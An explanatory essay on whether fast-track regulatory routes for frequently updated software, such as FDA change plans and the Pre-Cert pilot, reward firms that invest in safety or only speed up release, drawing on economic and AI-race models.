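# Regulation that permits rapid updates, and whether it makes firms compete on safety

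## What regulators can approve when products keep changing

Governments require the makers of many dangerous products to get permission before selling them. For medicines, aircraft and medical devices, that permission has traditionally meant product approval, in which a regulator reviews one version of a product and permits the sale of that version. This works well for products that are finished when they leave the factory, but software seldom is. Its makers keep correcting and extending it for as long as people use it, sometimes every few weeks, and each change raises the question of whether the old permission covers the new version.

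Some regulators therefore approve something broader than a single version of a product. A fast route is any regime that lets a qualifying firm release updates with less review or delay than the ordinary procedure. Researchers disagree about whether such regimes reward firms that invest in safety or mainly speed up release.

Medical devices are a good starting point because old rules now govern their newer software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers of Class II devices generally file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, a more demanding review based on clinical evidence. In the European Union, much of this work is done by notified bodies, independent organisations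 that a member state designates to assess products and quality systems before sale.

The American scheme evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will then stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA has nonetheless authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them through the 510(k) route. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) notes that device rules have typically covered "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. An adaptive algorithm can drift after approval even if its maker does not deliberately change anything.

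### One monitor, changed every month

Suppose a company sells a monitor of the brain's electrical activity and updates its software monthly. When the FDA cleared the monitor, its screen showed two computed measures. We can follow such a product through a few releases using hypothetical cases from the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

In January the engineers fix only a security hole, document the change and ship it. In February they fix a bug so that the software meets the cleared specification, and again they document the change and ship it. In March they remove one of the two measures because customers ignore it. The FDA sees no new risk in that, though the company must still work through the agency's remaining questions. In April they add a new measure. An error in the new calculation could lead a physician to a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in the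 cleared device guards against that error. The company must file a new 510(k) and may not sell the changed monitor until the FDA clears it.

By law, a change to a device needs new FDA review if it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Even ordinary product approval leaves much to the company, which makes the initial decision about whether a change meets this test. It has to compare each release with the last version the FDA cleared, so a series of small changes can add up to one that needs review. The company can release changes that don't need review immediately if its engineers can separate them from those that do.

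When review applies, it delays improvements. MedTech Dive (2026), a trade news outlet, reported that 510(k) clearance took about 156 days on average in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis of FDA data by the financial firm BTIG. At that pace, the April feature would reach hospitals in September. Premarket approval averaged almost 599 days, although a few outliers among only 23 approvals raised that figure. Both averages include entirely new devices, so they are at best a rough guide to the wait for a software update. The FDA missed its fiscal 2024 goal for total 510(k) decision time. A draft agreement described by MedTech Dive would lower the goal from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, but a product updated monthly would still go through more than three releases in 112 days.

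Review also delays repairs, which is a more awkward problem because patients meanwhile keep using a device that its maker knows is faulty. The FDA advises that a new 510(k) is likely necessary when a company changes a device to "mitigate a known risk" or in response to adverse events. A significant effect on safety or effectiveness counts even if it is an improvement. Security patches and fixes that only restore the cleared specification usually don't need a new 510(k), but they can be hard to distinguish from other repairs. Two of the FDA's examples concern laboratory software that merges new records into old ones. In one, a programmer made a coding error, so the fix restores the specification and the company can ship it. In the other, the written requirement was wrong. The engineers have to build a separate database, which changes the specification, so the company must go on to the FDA's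 questions about possible harm and the fix may have to wait.

The FDA is cautious because software changes can have unintended effects. An operating system upgrade, for example, can disrupt the code that controls the hardware. A rushed fix may introduce a new hazard, which an outside reviewer could catch. How useful that review is depends on how often the company's own checks would have missed the problem.

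### Five things to approve instead of a version

A regulator who trusts those checks, or can test them, can approve something other than each new version. The table describes the five main options in general terms, but actual regimes often combine them.

| What the regulator approves | Evidence examined | When | What the firm may then do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Its track record, staff, and engineering and quality practices | Before it gains the status, then at renewal or audit | Release products or updates within the scope of its status, with little or no separate review |
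| Its update process | Procedures for designing, testing, releasing and withdrawing versions | Before the first release under the process, then at audits | Release any version that has passed through the process |
| A plan of changes | A list of future changes and the test for each | Together with the original product | Make the listed changes once they pass; anything else returns to review |
| A supervised trial | The trial's design, limits and safeguards, then its results | Before the trial and while it runs | Serve a limited group of real customers until the trial ends |
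| A licence with conditions | The firm's ability to meet the conditions, then its reports and incidents | Before the licence and throughout its life | Operate and update the product for as long as it meets the conditions |

Each of these approaches has been tried or proposed. The FDA ran a pilot that certified software firms, and in 2022 Congress authorised the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The plan lists permitted future changes to a device and their tests, and the FDA approves it along with the device. Financial regulators run supervised trials called regulatory sandboxes, and several proposals for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, rely on licences.

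Process approval means permission to release later versions without separate review because the regulator has approved how the firm makes and tests them. With a change plan (PCCP), the brain monitor company could have described the new measure and the accuracy test it had to pass in its original application, then shipped the measure in April. Process approval would also have let it ship a measure that nobody had thought of when it applied. This gives the firm more freedom, but the regulator knows less about the product. Reviewers of a process, or of a whole firm, have to infer the safety of future versions from the habits of the people who will write them, whereas reviewers of a change plan at least know what will change.

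### What a careful firm has that a careless one lacks

Those habits leave evidence that an inspector can examine. Safety infrastructure is the staff, tests, monitoring and rollback systems that a firm maintains to find and correct hazards in its products. Regression testing is a basic part of it, in which engineers rerun old tests on every new version to check that changes haven't broken something that used to work. The monitor's maker, for example, might feed a thousand stored recordings through each release and compare the readings with the correct ones. Such tests catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Telemetry, the data that products in use send back automatically, can reveal some of the others, such as a jump in crashes at one hospital. Rollback returns every device to the previous version. Without it, a firm may take weeks to remove a fault it already knows about.

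The FDA already relies on this kind of infrastructure. Its quality-system rules require device makers to approve and document design changes whether or not the agency reviews them, and the FDA cites those rules as its reason for allowing many software changes without a new 510(k).

Safety competition is rivalry in which a firm gains customers, market access or time by being demonstrably safer than its rivals. It is harder to start than competition on price or features because safety infrastructure is expensive and buyers can hardly see it. A hospital might choose a monitor for its lower rate of false readings, or a regulator might let the monitor's maker ship in April while a rival with no rollback system waits until September. In both cases, the hospital or regulator has to be able to tell which firm is safer. A firm can also engage in cosmetic compliance, which means meeting a regime's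 conditions on paper without the infrastructure those conditions are meant to show, for instance by writing a rollback procedure that nobody has rehearsed.

### Management-based regulation

The idea behind process approval predates the software it now applies to. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished three points at which a regulator can intervene. It can prescribe what firms do, such as the equipment they install, or set a result they must achieve, such as a limit on emissions. The third approach, which they called management-based regulation, is to require firms to study their own hazards, write a plan to control them and, usually, follow it.

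Coglianese and Lazer argue that regulators can prescribe equipment when firms are similar and their technology is stable, or set a required result when they can measure it easily. When neither condition holds, firms know far more about their own risks than any inspector, so regulators should make them use that knowledge. Software that changes monthly fits this description, since Coglianese and Lazer count variation over time as well as between firms. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to AI because they consider its uses too varied and changeable for fixed rules. They make an exception for narrow products, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which can still take the ordinary braking test.

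Coglianese and Lazer use a small decision model to analyse whether firms will use what they know. A firm first chooses whether to study its hazards and write a plan, at a cost C. If it does, it then learns M, its own net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. Without regulation, it plans only if the expected gain E(M) exceeds C, and acts only if M turns out to be positive. The regulator can add one expected penalty for failing to plan and another for planning but failing to act. If E(M) is below C but M would prove positive, the penalty for not planning is enough, because once the firm has planned, it will act in its own interest. If M is negative as well, which Coglianese and Lazer think is probably the most common case, the regulator needs both penalties, so it must be able to judge the quality of the plan and check whether the firm carries it out.

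Enforcing only the second step can discourage firms from looking for problems. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of uncovering a change worth $1 million to the firm, and a 10% chance of uncovering one that the regulator will force it to make at a cost of $2 million. On average the firm loses $100,000, even before paying for the study, so it does better not to run it. Similarly, a company that expects a five-month review for every hazard its telemetry detects has some reason to detect fewer.

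This leads to the main known weakness, which is that firms "may simply go through the motions or game the system", as Coglianese and Lazer put it. The conditions that make other kinds of rule impractical also make it hard for inspectors to recognise good management. Their best evidence comes from food safety. Under a system known as HACCP, American regulators began in the late 1990s to require meat and fish processors to identify the points where contamination could enter, set a limit for each point, and monitor and record it. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant throughout. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials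 in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review the plans already written. Regulators who approve plans instead of products can therefore still face a backlog.

Yet salmonella in sampled meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60% from its earlier level, depending on the product. This before-and-after comparison did not control for other changes in those years, so it cannot show how much HACCP contributed. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) had a better design. It compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them subject to the planning rules for toxic chemicals that fourteen states adopted in the 1990s. Plants under the rules cut their toxic releases by more. This is decent evidence that compulsory planning can change what firms do, even when much of the paperwork is poor. It is weaker evidence about fast routes,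 because those states required planning without offering quicker market access in return. Coglianese and Crum, who cite Bennear's result in favour of the approach, still expect compliance to decline into pro forma paperwork unless regulators or third parties audit it.

### A prize or a discount

Offering speed as the return for good management changes the firm's calculation, and there are two rival expectations about how.

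On one view, a fast approval route rewards careful firms because only they can qualify. A company that already runs regression tests and can roll back a bad release has little more to do, while a careless one would have to build all of it first. The months saved reward the careful company for safety work that its customers would never have paid for, because they cannot see it. Careless rivals lose sales until they catch up. Coglianese and Lazer similarly suggest that a firm's choice to undergo a voluntary audit may reveal something about its risks, so that inspectors can concentrate on the firms that declined.

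The opposing view is that a fast route simply means less review, and that every firm will use it to ship sooner. Describing a safety system in a document costs less than building one. If an assessor cannot tell a rehearsed rollback procedure from an unrehearsed one, both companies will qualify, and the one that spent less on safety will have the advantage. Private assessors may make this worse, since firms choose and pay them, and Coglianese and Lazer expect such auditors to be at least marginally more lenient than government inspectors. Even a careful company might use all the time it saves to release more updates rather than do more testing.

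Both sides expect updates to arrive sooner and can count faster fixes as a benefit. They disagree about which firms get in and what a firm must build first.

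## Testing whether a fast route rewards safety or only speed

A small model of one firm's choice, using only hypothetical figures, illustrates what this disagreement depends on.

Suppose a company ships six updates a year, and a fast route would bring each to market four months sooner. If each month gained is worth $0.5 million, the route saves the company S = 6 × 4 × $0.5 million = $12 million a year. Safety infrastructure costs C = $3 million a year. A firm with the infrastructure passes the regulator's appraisal with probability p, while a firm without it can pass through cosmetic compliance, with probability q. For simplicity, the paperwork costs nothing.

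On average, a firm that invests gains pS − C and a firm that doesn't gains qS. Investing therefore pays when

(p − q)S > C

If the appraiser is fairly sharp, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, a firm that invests gains 0.9 × $12 million − $3 million = $7.8 million, while a firm that only writes the documents gains $2.4 million. If the appraiser is easier to fool, with q = 0.8 and everything else unchanged, investing still yields $7.8 million, but only writing the documents yields $9.6 million. With these figures, only writing the documents is more profitable when q is above 0.65, so people who disagree about fast routes may be assuming different values of q.

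Firm size also matters, because much of the infrastructure costs about the same regardless of sales. A company a quarter as large might save only $3 million a year from the same route. Even with the sharp appraiser, investing would raise its expected gain by only 0.7 × $3 million = $2.1 million, which is less than the infrastructure costs. So even an excellent appraisal might lead only large firms to invest.

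Making the route more generous can make investing worthwhile, since even with q = 0.8 investing pays once S passes $30 million, but it also attracts firms that have no hope of meeting the standard honestly. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this problem for drug trials. In its example, a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. A company that knowingly tests an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million on average if approval is worth $1 billion. In the $1 billion case, with twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

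Their remedy is to make the test stricter as approval becomes more valuable, keeping the chance of a false approval below the cost of applying divided by the value of approval. In the fast-route example with q = 0.2, an application that cost slightly more than $2.4 million would keep bluffers out and still leave the careful company more than $5 million ahead. Bates and colleagues also applied simplified versions of the FDA's drug standards to a placebo worth $10 billion if approved, with trials costing $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, the company loses about $44 million on average. If one success out of two is enough, it gains $444 million. These calculations leave out lawsuits, sceptical insurers and damaged reputations. They also assume that the company knows its drug is useless, which is seldom true. The assumption that a company knows its own product's weaknesses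 is more realistic for software firms, which generally know whether they have ever rehearsed a rollback.

### Catching firms after entry

The regulator can also tell the two kinds of firm apart after the appraisal. Suppose that each year it catches an admitted firm without the infrastructure with probability m, and that the firm then loses $24 million, or two years' worth of saved time. With q = 0.8, cosmetic compliance yields 0.8 × ($12 million − m × $24 million). If m exceeds about 9.4%, this is less than the $7.8 million from investing.

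Catching one offender in ten is not a demanding target, which is encouraging for regulators who doubt their own appraisals. But the required penalty grows quickly as inspection gets weaker. If m is 5%, the firm must stand to lose $45 million, and if m is 2%, about $112 million. A regulator may hesitate to impose a loss that large, particularly on a firm whose customers depend on the product, and a firm that expects hesitation will take the threat less seriously. So m depends on how willing regulators are to withdraw permission as well as on how well they inspect.

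The incentive to invest also weakens if the regulator wrongly withdraws permission from admitted firms that do have the infrastructure. If this happens to 3% of them, m has to reach almost 13% before investing is the better choice again.

### Failures per update and failures in total

A fast route can make every update safer and still increase the number of failures, if firms release enough additional updates. The public cares about harm, but in the model so far, the infrastructure counts as good in itself.

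If a company releases two updates a year under ordinary review, each with a 4% chance of causing a serious failure, the expected number of serious failures is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 a year. Suppose the fast route leads the same company to test better and release six updates a year, each with a 2% chance. The expected number is then 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. The risk per update has halved but the expected number of failures has risen by half, so a regulator who published only the risk per update would report a success.

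Counting repairs can make the fast route the safer one. Suppose the company also discovers two faults a year in the product already in use, and each causes 0.01 failures a month until the fix arrives. Ordinary review delays each fix by four months, which adds 2 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.08 failures and brings the slow regime's total to 0.16. If the fast route lets the company ship both fixes at once, its total stays at 0.12, making it the safer regime. The two regimes tie when each known fault causes 0.005 failures a month. This calculation should include only fixes that ordinary review would have delayed. Under the FDA's rules for software changes, many security patches and simple bug fixes never had to wait.

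The sum also gives all failures equal weight. A regulator who fears one catastrophic release more than many small faults would weight them differently, and quick repairs do little about irreversible harm.

In March 2011, Mozilla began releasing a major version of its Firefox web browser every six weeks instead of about once a year. No regulator was involved, but the change provides real data on what happens when a software maker speeds up. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, compared crash reports and bug records from before and after the change. After allowing for the time between releases, they found a negligible difference in the number of bugs that appeared after release. Developers fixed bugs significantly faster but fixed a smaller share of them, because fixes for harder bugs slipped to later versions. The rapid releases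 also crashed sooner after the user started the program.

These results suggest that releasing more often need not increase the number of faults proportionally, partly because developers have less time to introduce them before each release. Mozilla also had thousands of automated tests and several tiers of volunteer testers, reaching about ten million people at the last stage. A firm without this testing might do much worse. Mozilla could also let users find problems because a browser crash is a nuisance, but the maker of a brain monitor could not safely do the same.

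### A race in which safety only slows a team down

The value of a month is also fixed in the small model. In a real market it depends on rivals, and a month's lead may be worth far more to a firm when a competitor is close behind. The best-known formal model of this competitive pressure is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which is about a race to build the first very powerful AI.

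In their model, n teams compete. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The outcome is worth 1 to a team if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

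Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. Against this, the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ/(en)

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity falls by half, the danger disappears altogether, because winning is no longer worth the risk.

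Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when the two teams in the first example can see each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see a close rival has little room for caution. This result is about disclosing capability, so it doesn't count against rules that make firms disclose information about safety. Firms can compete on safety only if customers and regulators know how safe they are, and in this model nobody rewards a team for being safe.

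The model also has no regulator, and the race ends at a single finish, with no later versions to repair. A crude fast route can be added by having a regulator give back a fraction a of the time that precautions take, which changes a team's score to c − (1 − a)s and moves the balance to s = µ/((1 − a)en). If the regulator returns half the time, five teams double their safety from 0.2 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. This works only if the regulator can see s. If every team gets the same head start regardless of its precautions, the head starts cancel out and safety stays at 0.2.

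### When regulating a race helps and when it hurts

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which teams play safe or unsafe in each of many rounds. Playing safe costs money and moves a team forward at speed 1, while playing unsafe is free and moves it at a higher speed v. Each round brings in some income, which two competing teams share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability d of a disaster that wipes out its winnings, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk. The model represents regulation as a fixed chance in each round that an unsafe team is exposed and earns nothing for that round. Teams tend to copy whichever teams are doing well.

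When the finish is near, the prize far outweighs everything else, and the outcome depends on two thresholds for d, the probability that an unsafe team loses its winnings. If both teams play unsafe, they finish v times faster but risk losing their winnings, so both would be better off playing safe if d is above 1 − 1/v. A safe team wins half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, so it wins three times as much across the two kinds of opponent, before counting its speed and its risk. Safe play therefore spreads by imitation only if d is above 1 − 1/(3v).

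With v = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the fear of disaster is enough to make teams play safe, so regulation adds nothing. Between 33% and 78%, all the teams would gain from safe play but they drift into unsafe play, so a regulator can help by restraining them. Below 33%, the teams themselves benefit from taking the risk for speed, and regulation lowers their welfare. With more than two teams, the middle range grows and the top range disappears.

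A regulator should be wary of the lowest-risk zone, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the racers. Even their extension in which a disaster hits several teams leaves out harm to patients and bystanders. Counting that harm would make caution worthwhile at a risk much lower than 33%.

The distance to the finish also matters. When the finish is far off, regular income outweighs the prize, and teams mostly play safe without much pressure. A regulator who exposes unsafe teams then deprives them of income they value, although very heavy monitoring can also deter risks worth taking. Companies that sell monthly software updates are arguably closer to this case, since they earn money from each version and have no finish line. A laboratory that believes the first firm to reach some level of AI will dominate is closer to a race with a near finish, where losing a round's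 income hardly matters.

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to the design of a fast route because its reward is speed. In it, some safe teams speed up other safe teams, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, while others slow down unsafe teams. Either action also slows the team that takes it. In the middle zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour at least as well as reward does. Reward works better only when it slows the giver considerably and speeds up the recipient by much more. When risk is low, however, strong punishment prevents fast development that would have been beneficial, while reward does not. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and suggest that strong sanctions may suit products known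 to be risky, such as new aircraft models and medical products.

Rewards work poorly in that model partly because teams lose speed by granting them, so teams that stay safe but reward nobody do better than safe teams that reward others. A regulator isn't in the race, so it would lose no speed by granting rewards. If it could make safe teams faster than unsafe ones, the safe teams would win the prize and safety would spread as others copied them. But everyone in the model sees correctly who played safe in the last round, so no team can fake compliance. Teams also never repair what they have released, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore how accidents might delay the finish or reduce public trust.

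### Do firms behave like racers?

People do not follow these models closely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race, in which an unsafe move covered 1.5 steps and a safe one covered 1. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Later analysis of 338 players suggested that people chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had chosen it, and when they were behind. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main prediction had failed, so the patterns need a new test. The experiment also studied individuals rather than companies.

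If the finding holds, firms that don't qualify for a fast route may cut corners to catch up with those that do, instead of making the investments the route was meant to encourage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar split in a theoretical two-firm game. In one pattern of play, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what current safety work can support and then pauses, while the follower always races. But under a fast route, followers would still face ordinary review of each version, which limits how much they can gain by hurrying.

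Competition can also increase investment in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled companies that build products, such as a travel agency's chatbot, on a large AI model from one supplier. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties. An agency that prevents such errors has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. As a result, the competing agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The supplier may invest too little, because others keep part of the benefit. Tsoy also found that minimum safety rules raise investment, though strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

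The race models and Tsoy's model reach opposite results largely because they make different assumptions about when an unsafe firm faces the consequences of its choices. In Tsoy's model, it faces them with every sale. In a race, it may face them only after it has won, and much of the harm may fall on others. Tsoy's model also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A fast route may only have to strengthen an existing incentive where harm shows up quickly and falls on customers, but it has to supply almost the whole incentive where harm is slow or falls on strangers.

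Even real improvements in safety may lead firms to go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories whose race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every laboratory raises the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk falls to 53.6%. Part of the benefit is lost because the laboratories also raise the share they use to advance capability, from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Gan took the main inputs from a hypothetical scenario, so the percentages are weak evidence about real laboratories. The mechanism is more plausible, and it is the same one that turned two risky updates a year into six safer ones.

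### What an evaluation has to measure

Regulators often know how much sooner a fast route gets products to market, but this time saving rises whether the route rewards safety or only speed. Determining which it rewards takes several other measurements.

| Measurement | If the route rewards safety | If it only speeds up release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending before and after entry | Rises before entry and stays up | Stays flat, or rises for the appraisal and then drops |
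| Failures per update | Fall | Stay level or rise |
| Total failures in a year | Fall, or at least grow more slowly than the number of updates | Grow with the number of updates |
| Time to repair a known fault | Falls, including for difficult faults | Falls for easy faults while difficult ones wait |
| Market share | Moves towards firms with fewer failures | Moves towards the firms that release most, or the largest |

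Safety spending should include staff time and tests that engineers actually run, since a budget line, like a written procedure, can exist only for show. It also helps to separate firms that added safety measures to qualify for the fast route from firms that already had them. If spending never changes, the route has not made any firm more careful, though it may still move business towards firms that already were.

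Software teams already have definitions for some of the other rows. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, defines the change fail rate as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, often a rollback or an urgent fix, and recovery time as how long a team takes to recover from such a deployment. Neither measure is enough for a safety regulator. A monitor that misreads one patient in a thousand might never trigger an urgent fix. Recovery time also leaves out old faults still waiting for repair, which reversed the ranking in the example above. A regulator would need to measure time from when the firm first learns of a fault and include faults that nobody has fixed, or it would miss the pattern that Khomh and colleagues found in Firefox.

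All of these figures need a comparison group, because firms that volunteer for a fast route probably differ from those that don't, and a careful firm would have had few failures anyway. If more firms qualify than the regulator can handle, it can admit them in random order and compare the early entrants with those still waiting. Sometimes the comparison can be made within one product. *Moving Targets*, a study of Firefox's security, compared vulnerabilities reported in the browser's rapid releases with those in its slower, extended releases, which removes many other explanations for a difference. Comparing reported failures between firms is riskier, since a firm that installs telemetry will discover failures it used to miss and may look worse even though it has improved. Independent counts, such as hospital records, avoid some of that problem.

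Sample size is a further obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2% of updates, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 1,140 updates from each group. Nineteen firms on the fast route, each releasing six updates a year, would take ten years to produce that many. If firms in the comparison group each released two a year, it would take 57 of them to do so over the same period. A small pilot can show whether firms built anything and how fast they repair faults, but it is very unlikely to show whether serious failures became rarer.

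## Certifying the firm or its update process

The best-known attempt to certify software firms was the FDA's Software Precertification pilot, usually called Pre-Cert, which had only nine participants. The FDA announced it in July 2017 and closed it in September 2022. The agency wanted to know whether it could appraise a company once and then review that company's products lightly or not at all. Apple, Fitbit and the healthcare company Roche took part, as Clinical Research News reported in *FDA Exploring New Approach To Software Oversight* (2019).

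The pilot covered software that does a medical job without being part of a hardware device, such as a phone app that looks for irregular heartbeats. The brain monitor in the earlier example would not have qualified at first, because its software runs inside a machine. The FDA set out its plan in *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a working model that it had revised twice after public comment. It argued that reading the code may not reveal how safe such software is, partly because the software's effect on patients is often indirect.

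### Four steps to market

A company would start with an excellence appraisal, in which appraisers would spend two to five days talking to its engineers and clinical staff, examining its processes and picking out existing products that showed those processes at work. They would judge the company on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and proactive culture, which means looking for problems and learning from them. Because these principles can't be inspected directly, the FDA divided them into smaller elements under twelve headings, including risk management, change control and testing. For each element, the company would describe what it did, how it measured the result, its target and the recent trend.

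In the next step, review determination, the company would work out how much review its product needed. The FDA planned to use an international grid that sorts software into four types, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output determines treatment. An app that diagnoses a serious condition is type III, while one that only informs a physician's decisions about the same condition is type I. A company would therefore have had a reason to understate what its product did. The FDA wanted companies to describe their products to the public in a standard format, which would have made an understated description easier to challenge.

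The product would then go straight to market or into a streamlined review, depending on its type and the company's certification. Reviewers would already have the appraisal's findings on how the company designs and tests software, so they could focus on the product itself.

After release, the company would monitor the product's real-world performance and send the FDA summaries of its indicators, perhaps every quarter, explaining anything unusual. Recurring safety problems, a merger or a move into a new area of medicine could trigger another appraisal. An improvement in the company's processes could also trigger one, but the FDA expected that a shorter appraisal or a check of documents would then be enough.

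### What a certificate would have been worth

The FDA proposed two levels of certification. Level 1 would have let a company release certain low-risk software without review, and Level 2 would have added certain moderate-risk software. Other products would have received the streamlined review. An early FDA concept paper, *Software Precertification Program Model*, also listed "certain modifications" among the things a company could release without review. For a company that ships updates every month, this may have mattered more than skipping review of new products.

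Both levels required excellence on all five principles, but Level 2 was only for companies that had already delivered and maintained software successfully. A start-up with the same tests, telemetry and rollback system as an established rival would have had to wait for review of a moderate-risk product that the rival could release at once. The FDA had a sensible reason for this, since a good record over several years is harder to fake than a good procedure. But the route would have rewarded companies for being established as well as for being careful. Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, noted that newcomers would also have less data to support an appraisal.

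The FDA listed greater confidence in certified companies among patients, insurers and venture capitalists as an expected benefit of certification. That could have led to some competition on safety, because customers who cannot see a company's tests can see its certificate. However, the FDA did not intend to publish individual companies' indicator reports. A hospital choosing between two Level 2 companies would not have known which had fewer failures, so neither company would have won its business by being safer.

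Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who mostly represents established device makers, told Al-Faruque he suspected the FDA wanted to publish such data to embarrass companies into changing. He was describing regulatory power rather than praising the idea, but publication would have given companies a stronger reason to compete on safety than the private reports in the working model.

### The senators' objections

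Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith challenged the pilot in October 2018. They were concerned that the FDA would certify developers rather than products, according to *Warren, Murray, Smith Press FDA on Oversight of Digital Health Devices* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2018). In a passage quoted by MedTech Dive, they complained that the pilot relied on the potential of design standards and post-market data to shorten or remove premarket review. Post-market monitoring finds a fault only once patients are using the product, so a regulator who relies on it accepts some harm that an earlier review might have prevented.

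The senators also doubted that the pilot was legal. They asked which laws authorised it and whether the FDA would need new powers to certify companies outside it. According to a news report excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Elizabeth Warren, Colleagues Pen Critical Letter* (2018), the 12-page letter contained at least 50 questions, including how the agency would pay for the programme without its usual user fees.

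An FDA spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency remained committed to oversight that ensures safe and effective products and would answer the senators directly. Three months later, the FDA published its working model, which addressed some of the same points. The agency promised that certified companies' products would still have to meet the ordinary legal standard for safety and effectiveness, and that it would test whether its new approach gave the same assurance as the old one. It planned to run the pilot under its existing powers but conceded that a full programme might need a new law, an issue Thompson had been warning it about for years.

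### Mock reviews beside real ones

The FDA limited the pilot to nine participants because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it imposes identical reporting demands on ten or more people or companies. The FDA explained this in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022).

In retrospective tests of the idea, FDA staff took applications the agency had already reviewed and asked whether an appraisal could have replaced some of the software documents in them. In prospective tests, volunteers applied to sell new products through De Novo, the ordinary route for a device of low or moderate risk that has no close equivalent on the market. The FDA planned to compare each ordinary review with a mock package containing the results of an appraisal and a streamlined review. The mock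 package did not affect the real decision.

In the retrospective tests, reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was certified, if they weren't expected to check the basis for it, or with a full appraisal report that they could study in depth. Summaries of intermediate length left them with more questions than answers, especially if they had never seen an appraisal. *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (Lenz, 2022) points out that writing the full report might be as much work as writing the documents it replaced. If so, the company saves time only when reviewers accept the certification without a full report.

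The prospective tests ran into a legal difficulty. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device with its own rules, which later makers of similar devices have to follow. Any special rules the agency wrote for a pilot participant would therefore have bound companies outside the pilot. There were also few products to test, because the pilot had only nine companies and one permitted route. The FDA eventually decided that De Novo applications were not the best way to test the programme.

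The FDA also could not make participants provide information beyond what the law already required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but in such different forms that the agency struggled to develop a consistent method from it.

### What the appraisals revealed

The FDA began its appraisals without preset criteria because it did not want to narrow the design too early. As a result, the findings were too general to support regulatory decisions. The final report recommends that any future programme define in advance what appraisers will examine, and that it use specially trained teams so that two appraisals of the same company reach similar results.

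The FDA gathered more than 250 indicators and metrics from site visits, appraisals, public comments and published research. Many overlapped, because companies used different names and formulas for much the same thing. The agency sorted the common ones into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services and security. The nine companies were very different, so this overlap is encouraging for anyone who hopes to compare them.

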